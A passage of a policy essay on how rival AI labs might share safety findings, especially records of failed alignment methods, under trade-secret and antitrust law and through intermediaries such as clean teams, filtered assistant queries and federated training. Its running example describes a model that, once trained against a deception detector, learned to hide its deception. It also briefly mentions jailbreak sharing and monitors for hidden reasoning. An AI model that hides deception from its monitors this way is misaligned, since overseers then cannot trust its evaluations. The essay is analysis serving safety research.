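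| Return or destroy | Hands back the files and keeps the memories | The lab deletes the files and any saved notes | The lab may have to delete the trained version |

Labs could disagree most about the residual-knowledge clause. Lab B might argue that a model's weights are its memory and that the assistant may use whatever it has learned. B could then train on the entire record and keep the benefit permanently, so the clause would cancel the rest of the agreement. Lab A would reply that training on a document is deliberate memorisation. A's reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause, but labs would do better to specify which assistants may read the records, whether anyone may train on them, and what the recipient must delete.

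A and B would also need a rule about who can use the assistant. If B sold access to a model trained on A's logs, a customer might extract A's secret, which would put B in breach and could end the secret's legal protection. The risk is lower if only B's staff can use the assistant.

### Lawsuits between AI companies

According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers attribute the growing use of trade secret lawsuits to competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. The most relevant case so far is the suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired them to obtain its secrets. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential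 material.

xAI sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI in September. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. As Beck Reed Riden explains, the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. xAI had even weakened its own case. It had obtained a court order keeping Li out of OpenAI, which then withdrew the job offer, so OpenAI had no chance to use anything Li might have taken.

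Lin dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation during recruitment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that Lin considered questions about past projects routine in hiring and was unwilling to make employers liable for asking them.

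xAI appealed, and MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling sets "an impossibly high bar" and shows wrongdoers how to avoid liability. No decision on the appeal appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The ruling is somewhat reassuring for labs whose staff hear things informally, but it would help less with a planned exchange. xAI could not show that OpenAI had received any secrets, whereas two labs that sign an agreement and transfer files create proof of receipt. A later dispute would therefore be about how the recipient used the files.

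OpenAI and Apple are also suing each other over trade secrets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July, accusing them of taking secrets for OpenAI's planned consumer devices. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, claiming that Apple had gained confidential plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Each company denies the other's claims. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), Apple says a court has ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

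Trade secret disputes extend to companies that supply training data. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's claim that a former employee downloaded more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, while in contact with Mercor.

These disputes concern source code, device plans and customer documents, not safety findings. That fits the view that labs fight over material they can sell, but labs may simply have shared too few safety findings for disputes to arise.

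### Staff who change employer

California makes it easy for researchers to change employers. Since 1872, its law has voided agreements not to work for a competitor, with few exceptions. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which employers elsewhere can use to argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar job. Beck Reed Riden notes that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation in California.

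Economists have found that rules on non-compete clauses affect how often workers change employers. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that computer industry workers in California changed employers more often than those in other states' technology clusters, while Californians in other industries did not. Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-compete clauses for technology workers provides cleaner evidence. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Locked In?* (2022), estimated that the ban increased mobility by 11% and new employees' pay by 4%. Neither study measured how much research knowledge workers took with them.

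Other places give employers more control. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-compete clauses lasting up to a year.

Researchers who change employers may take their skills but not their old employer's documents. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee memorised at work can also be trade secrets, though the instruction treats personal skills separately. Facts and skills are hard to separate in a researcher's expectations about which methods will work. The finding that training against deception failed on a model of a particular size may belong to the old employer, while a general wariness of such methods looks more like skill, even if it came from the same experiment.

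Staff moves between labs have been a fairly good way to spread tacit judgement, the part of safety knowledge that formal agreements handle worst. Automating research could make them less effective. If AI agents run most of the experiments and write the logs, fewer departing employees will remember what failed, and any assistant trained on those logs will stay with the lab that owns it. Rivals could then hire half of a lab's safety team without learning most of its negative results.

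### Limits that a lab cannot waive alone

Experiment logs can contain other people's information. A record of how a deployed model misbehaved may include customers' conversations, which the lab has promised to keep private and which privacy law may protect. The lab may also have confidentiality agreements with data suppliers and outside testers. It would have to remove this material or ask permission to share it, and both take time.

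Sharing confidential material, such as a log, also creates another copy that can be stolen, and theft becomes easier if the recipient's security is weaker than the sender's. Some findings, such as working jailbreaks, could also be misused, which is a reason to restrict them even under a good contract.

Laws that require safety reports still let developers keep some information secret. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A rival can therefore learn that a lab has withheld something without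 learning what it is.

These redactions probably do little to keep failed alignment methods private, because the law does not require labs to publish them. xAI has contested even a milder duty, challenging a separate California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. It argues that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported in July 2026 that a court had refused to block the law and that xAI's appeal was under way.

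### How the five items fare

Most of the sample items can qualify as trade secrets. A contract can cover all of them, but it would work better for some than for others.

| Item | Likely to be a trade secret? | Main difficulty in sharing it under contract |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on current models | Doubtful, since outsiders can find it by testing the model | Misuse if it leaks |
| A test result on an unreleased model | Yes, until the lab publishes it | Keeping it from the recipient's product teams |
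| The record of a failed alignment method | Yes, if a rival could not easily repeat the experiment | Nobody can see whether the recipient used it |
| A training codebase | Yes | High value, and a trained model may reproduce parts of it |
| A planned release date | Often, for a short time | Antitrust law, which a contract cannot waive |

The jailbreak is the easiest to share because its owner would lose little commercial value and wants the recipient to act on it. A test result soon stops being secret, so a confidentiality agreement lasting until release might be enough. Of the three, the codebase is the one companies go to court over, and a lab that accepted a rival's code would put its own engineers under suspicion for years.

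The record of the failed method falls between these cases. It is less valuable than the code and contains less that a model could reproduce, but any assistant that learns from it will use it in ways that neither lab can trace. The labs could avoid much of this trouble by not trying to trace its use. Lab A could license lab B to use the record for any research, including training internal assistants, and forbid only passing it on. B would no longer fear being accused of misuse, and A would keep the secret from everyone else.

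### Law or incentive

The owner of a trade secret may disclose it, so confidentiality law generally does not stop a lab from sharing its own records of finished experiments, including failures. A lab that cites trade secrets as a reason to withhold those records is usually expressing a preference. Confidentiality law can still prevent the lab from sharing information that belongs to customers or suppliers. A lab that publishes a trade secret also cannot make it secret again.

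Trade secret law also makes exchange easier. Without it, lab A could only hide a failure or disclose it to everyone. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed a related problem in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A confidentiality agreement lets lab B inspect a sample of A's records before the two agree on a trade.

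The remaining obstacle is that a lab may get too little in return for what it shares. Suppose that cleaning up a record costs its owner $20,000 and saves a rival an average of $100,000 in wasted experiments. If lab A gives 20 records to lab B, A spends $400,000 and gets nothing. If they swap 20 records each, both gain $1.6 million after costs. But if A has 60 records and B has 20, a full swap gains A $800,000 and B $5.6 million, so A benefits but still loses ground to its competitor.

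The figures are invented, but the lab with the most failures to share would be in this position in any full exchange. It could trade only records of similar value, or it could ask for payment. A contract can provide for either once the lab wants to make the exchange.

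## Passing knowledge through an intermediary

Two labs that want to swap records of similar value need someone to judge what each record is worth before either lab hands any over. An intermediary could read both sets of records and release only what the labs had agreed to share. US airlines and nuclear operators have used intermediaries in roughly this way for decades. AI labs have begun to give outside evaluators access, but those evaluators report on each lab separately.

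### The airlines' pooled data

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007, according to an FAA report to Congress (2020). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and employees' reports of their own mistakes and near misses. By April 2019, participants included 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, as well as universities, manufacturers and maintenance firms, according to the business aviation trade association NBAA (2019).

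The airlines send their confidential data to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE removes information associated with the operator (NBAA, 2017) and combines the rest. A board directs what MITRE does with the data. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their own safety performance with a de-identified average. An airline might learn that its crews get more ground-proximity warnings than average, but not which competitor gets the fewest.

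Federal law exempts voluntarily submitted safety data of this kind from freedom of information requests. The FAA also may not use data from an airline's flight-recorder programme to punish the airline, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

According to the programme's own history on the ASIAS website, an analysis of terrain warnings led to three new safety measures. In 2014 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. The programme's overall benefit is harder to measure. The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the Flight Safety Foundation credits that team with the fall, and ASIAS began only near the end of the period.

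### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and operating errors to INPO, which analyses the reports and sends warnings and lessons to the whole industry. Members also lend experienced staff to the teams that inspect each plant about every two years.

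INPO hides very little from its members. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed chief executives one another's ratings, by name. The public does not see the ratings. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold from the public reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence.

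US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Plants run for longer when they break down less often, so the improvement fits the view that INPO helped. But regulation also became stricter in those years, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Private criticism can also fail. Rees recounts that INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator found that operators slept on duty and shut it in 1987.

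### Where the comparison with labs fails

Airlines compete on fares, routes and service but hardly on safety methods, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. When INPO began, most of its member utilities were local monopolies that did not compete with one another, and a second meltdown could have closed the whole nuclear industry. AI labs also have some shared interest in safety, because a catastrophe caused by one lab's model would bring regulation or public anger on the others. But labs do partly compete on safety methods, so the lab with the best safety research has more to lose by pooling it than an airline does.

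Removing names also protects labs much less than it protects airlines. A record could have come from any of 47 airlines, but if only two labs contribute, each knows that the other wrote every record that isn't its own. Even among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the size of a model or an unusual training method could identify its developer. Averages are also more useful to airlines, which fly similar aircraft and count the same events thousands of times, than to a research assistant evaluating a single failed experiment.

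INPO is therefore the closer precedent for labs. Its members know whose failure they are reading about, and they rely on keeping that information confidential from outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded evaluators. Amodei wanted them to check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the lab trains its models and the finished products, rather than to pool knowledge. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

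Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. By 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal AI legislation.

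The White House also took up outside audits. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
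- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Under this arrangement, an auditor's findings go to the company's board, and no layer involves sharing them with another signatory. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could compare some findings at those meetings. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It would also be a weak defence in an antitrust case, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that companies gain no immunity merely because federal officials knew of their cooperation and approved.

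OpenAI has been more restrictive than Anthropic. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much narrower. The pilot involves METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides on any request for more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against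 users.

### What an evaluator may carry from lab to lab

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle notice that one was about to repeat the other's failed experiment, but its published rules would stop it from saying so. METR (2026) described these rules in February, before the embedded work began. Only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model may know about its abilities or which lab made it. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a lab, and they are warned against even confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have.

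Neither lab appears to have published its contract with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start. Everything public suggests that evaluators have to keep different labs' secrets separate.

Testing methods can be shared more freely, since METR shares its own methodology and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Suppose an evaluator finds at lab A that a model trained against deception learned to hide it. The evaluator could write a general test for hidden deception and later run it at lab B. B would get a better test without learning what A had tried. Even if the evaluator said nothing about A, what they saw there would probably influence where they looked for problems at B.

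Published reports could carry findings to every lab, but developers can redact them. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible for a company that wants to slow the race, but the same rule could easily lead it to redact a record of a failed alignment method, because saving a rival a month of computing time also accelerates that rival.

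METR's publication terms are still better than they were. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. METR can now disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule particularly affects tacit judgement, which people mostly share by talking.

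In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The same objection applies when a rival's research assistant receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

An intermediary that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026 and, in May, tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses.

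### Three designs for research assistants

Evaluators have to keep each lab's information separate, so passing findings between labs would need an intermediary with a different job. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues compare designs by asking whether the raw information is hidden from whoever processes it, whether recipients can infer it from the result, whether everyone can check that the inputs are genuine and the result is correct, and who controls the rules.

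The table applies these questions to three designs. No two AI labs are publicly known to have tried any of them for safety research, so the assessments are predictions.

| Design | What passes | What leaks | Antitrust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean team compares both labs' records on a fixed question | A reviewed sentence or short summary | That the experiment took place, and what the team's members remember | Fairly low risk if the records are old and technical | Good, since the log stays with the team |
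| One lab's assistant answers a rival's queries through a filter | Many short answers | The asker's plans, and gradually the answerer's records | Higher risk, because the exchange is continuous and reciprocal | Moderate, and worse with every query |
| Both labs train an assistant in a secure environment | A shared research prior | Whatever the model memorises, if it leaves the environment | Uncertain, because both labs would take advice from one model | Good while the model stays inside, poor afterwards |

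### A failed method goes through a clean team

Companies planning a merger use clean teams to study both firms' confidential information and report filtered conclusions. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth Group* (2011), a federal appeals court found no conspiracy between two insurers that had exchanged averaged and general price information before merging, with outside lawyers policing the exchange. Two AI labs would justify their exchange by joint research rather than a merger. The failed attempt to train a model against deception, described in the first section, shows how this could work.

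1. Lab B wants to know whether the method is worth a month of computing time. The clean team turns this into a general question: has training against a deception detector reduced deception on separate tests? It puts the question on a list of 30 that goes to both labs, so that A cannot tell which one B cares about.
2. Lawyers for both labs approve the list and delete anything that touches on costs, products or launch dates.
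3. Each lab lets the team read its records of finished experiments on a computer that does not allow copying. It also provides an index of every experiment, so that the team can notice if a lab has supplied only its successes.
4. The team finds A's log and nothing relevant from B. It checks the size of the model, the length of training and how A discovered the deception.
5. The team drafts a sentence. A may remove details but may not change the conclusion, and the team must disclose that A removed something.
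6. Both labs receive the sentence and can add it to the documents their assistants search.

The released sentence might read: "In one careful trial on a large model, training against a deception detector improved the detector's score, but separate tests showed that the model had learned to hide its deception." B would know at once that the trial was A's.

The word "careful" and the description of the tests affect how far B should lower its estimate that the method is sound. In the first section's invented figures, a careful trial fails 20% of the time if the method is sound and 90% if it is not, so a failure lowers B's estimate from 50% to 18%. Suppose that half of all trials are careless, and that a sound method fails a careless trial 60% of the time. If the team released only the word "failed", B's assistant would have to allow for both kinds of trial. A sound method would then fail 40%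 of the time on average, and B's estimate would fall only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. Each detail that A removes in the fifth step moves B's estimate back towards 31%.

A clean team can also volunteer information that neither lab requested. If it saw that B was designing a monitor for hidden reasoning, it could tell B that A's log contained relevant examples. The labs would have to agree in advance on how much the team may volunteer, because each such disclosure to B reveals more about A.

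The team's members would remember what they read, so the labs would probably bar them from working for a competitor for a year or two. An AI model could do the reading instead, and the labs could delete it afterwards. Either way, the process has to be faster than the experiment it would make unnecessary. A six-week review is too slow for a lab deciding whether to run a month-long test, so the process best suits large, expensive experiments.

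An intermediary would help less with the other sample items. Labs can already share a jailbreak through the Forum. For a test result on an unreleased model, the team could report that at least one lab had a model past an agreed danger threshold, but if only two labs took part, this would tell B about A's next product. The team could also compare the parts of two codebases that measure deception and explain where they differ. In the second step, the lawyers would delete a planned release date.

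### Queries between two assistants

A faster design would let lab B's assistant question lab A's assistant through a gateway that the intermediary runs. The gateway rejects questions on forbidden subjects and removes details of B's plans from the rest. A's assistant then searches A's records inside A's own systems and drafts an answer that includes how strong the evidence is. A separate filter removes code, costs and dates before the answer goes back, and the intermediary logs everything.

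This would make the exchange of conclusions discussed with the agreement theorems practical, and an assistant could ask follow-up questions. But A's assistant would have to answer honestly. A could train it to exaggerate the failures of promising methods, and B could not check its answers, so the intermediary would need the right to compare a random sample of them with A's logs.

The main leak comes from asking many questions. Each answer may be harmless, but B's assistant could send thousands and gradually reconstruct A's research programme. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), puts a mathematical limit on this. The system adds random noise to its answers so that changing any one record changes the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor:

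P(answer from the records) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from the records with one changed)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. Privacy losses add up over repeated queries, so after 50 of them the limit rises to ε = 5 and the factor to about 148. The labs could set a total privacy budget and stop answering queries once B had used it.

Differential privacy works badly for the failed method, though, because it hides what B needs to know. If A had run a single trial, an answer with ε = 0.1 could lower B's estimate only from 50% to about 48%, compared with 18% for the unfiltered result. The technique works better for broad patterns. If the labs had 200 trials of one family of methods, the system could add noise of about 10 to the number of failures, and the reported failure rate would typically be within about 5 percentage points of a true rate of 70%. AI agents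 that run experiments by the hundred could produce enough trials for this, but expensive tests on the largest models would not.

Antitrust lawyers would probably worry more about this design than about a clean team, because it resembles the cardboard box makers' reciprocal exchange. It would help the labs considerably that their answers concern finished experiments instead of prices, but the filter would have to block sensitive topics reliably for years. The design helps protect trade secrets because A's log never leaves A, though B would still need a contract that allowed it to act on the answers.

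### Joint training in a sealed environment

The most ambitious design would train one research assistant on both labs' records without letting either lab see the other's. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described part of this design, federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights. A server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the result for another round.

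Competitors have done this outside AI safety. In the MELLODDY project, ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave, using more than 2.6 billion confidential data points. Each company kept the final part of its own model private. Wouter Heyndrickx and colleagues (2023) reported that all ten got better predictions than from their own data alone, with the largest gains in drug safety and in how the body processes drugs. This is encouraging, since chemists also leave many negative results unpublished. But alignment experiments may be harder to combine this way, because their logs are mostly prose and code, while compounds and laboratory measurements have standard formats.

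Federated learning alone would not keep two labs' data confidential. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from the updates that participants send during training. Cryptography can hide each participant's contribution inside the average, but when there are only two participants, each can calculate the other's contribution. If the shared weights are (A + B) / 2, lab A can double them and subtract its own to get B's.

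The labs could instead send encrypted records to a secure enclave, a processor designed so that even the owner of the machine cannot read what is running on it. The labs would first inspect the training program, then release the keys to their records only after the enclave proved that it was running that program. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted data from enclaves, as in the Foreshadow attack on Intel chips in 2018.

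What the labs do with the trained assistant matters more than where they train it. If each lab keeps a copy, it can try to extract text that the model has memorised. Adding noise during training would limit this, but it would also weaken the influence of any single log, so the assistant might not learn about the failed method at all. If the assistant stays in the enclave and only answers questions, neither lab gets a copy, but accumulating queries are still a problem, as in the previous design.

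If neither lab can inspect the other's records, B also cannot tell whether A left out its successes or included its launch plans. The labs would have to agree on a program to screen the records inside the enclave before training. If one lab wanted to leave the project, the only reliable way to remove its contribution would be to delete the assistant and train another without its records.

Joint training could qualify as a joint research venture under the 1993 Act. But two competitors taking research advice from the same assistant might start making the same choices, and a plaintiff could call that coordination. The labs could reduce the risk by using the shared assistant only to forecast experimental results and their own assistants to recommend which experiments to run.
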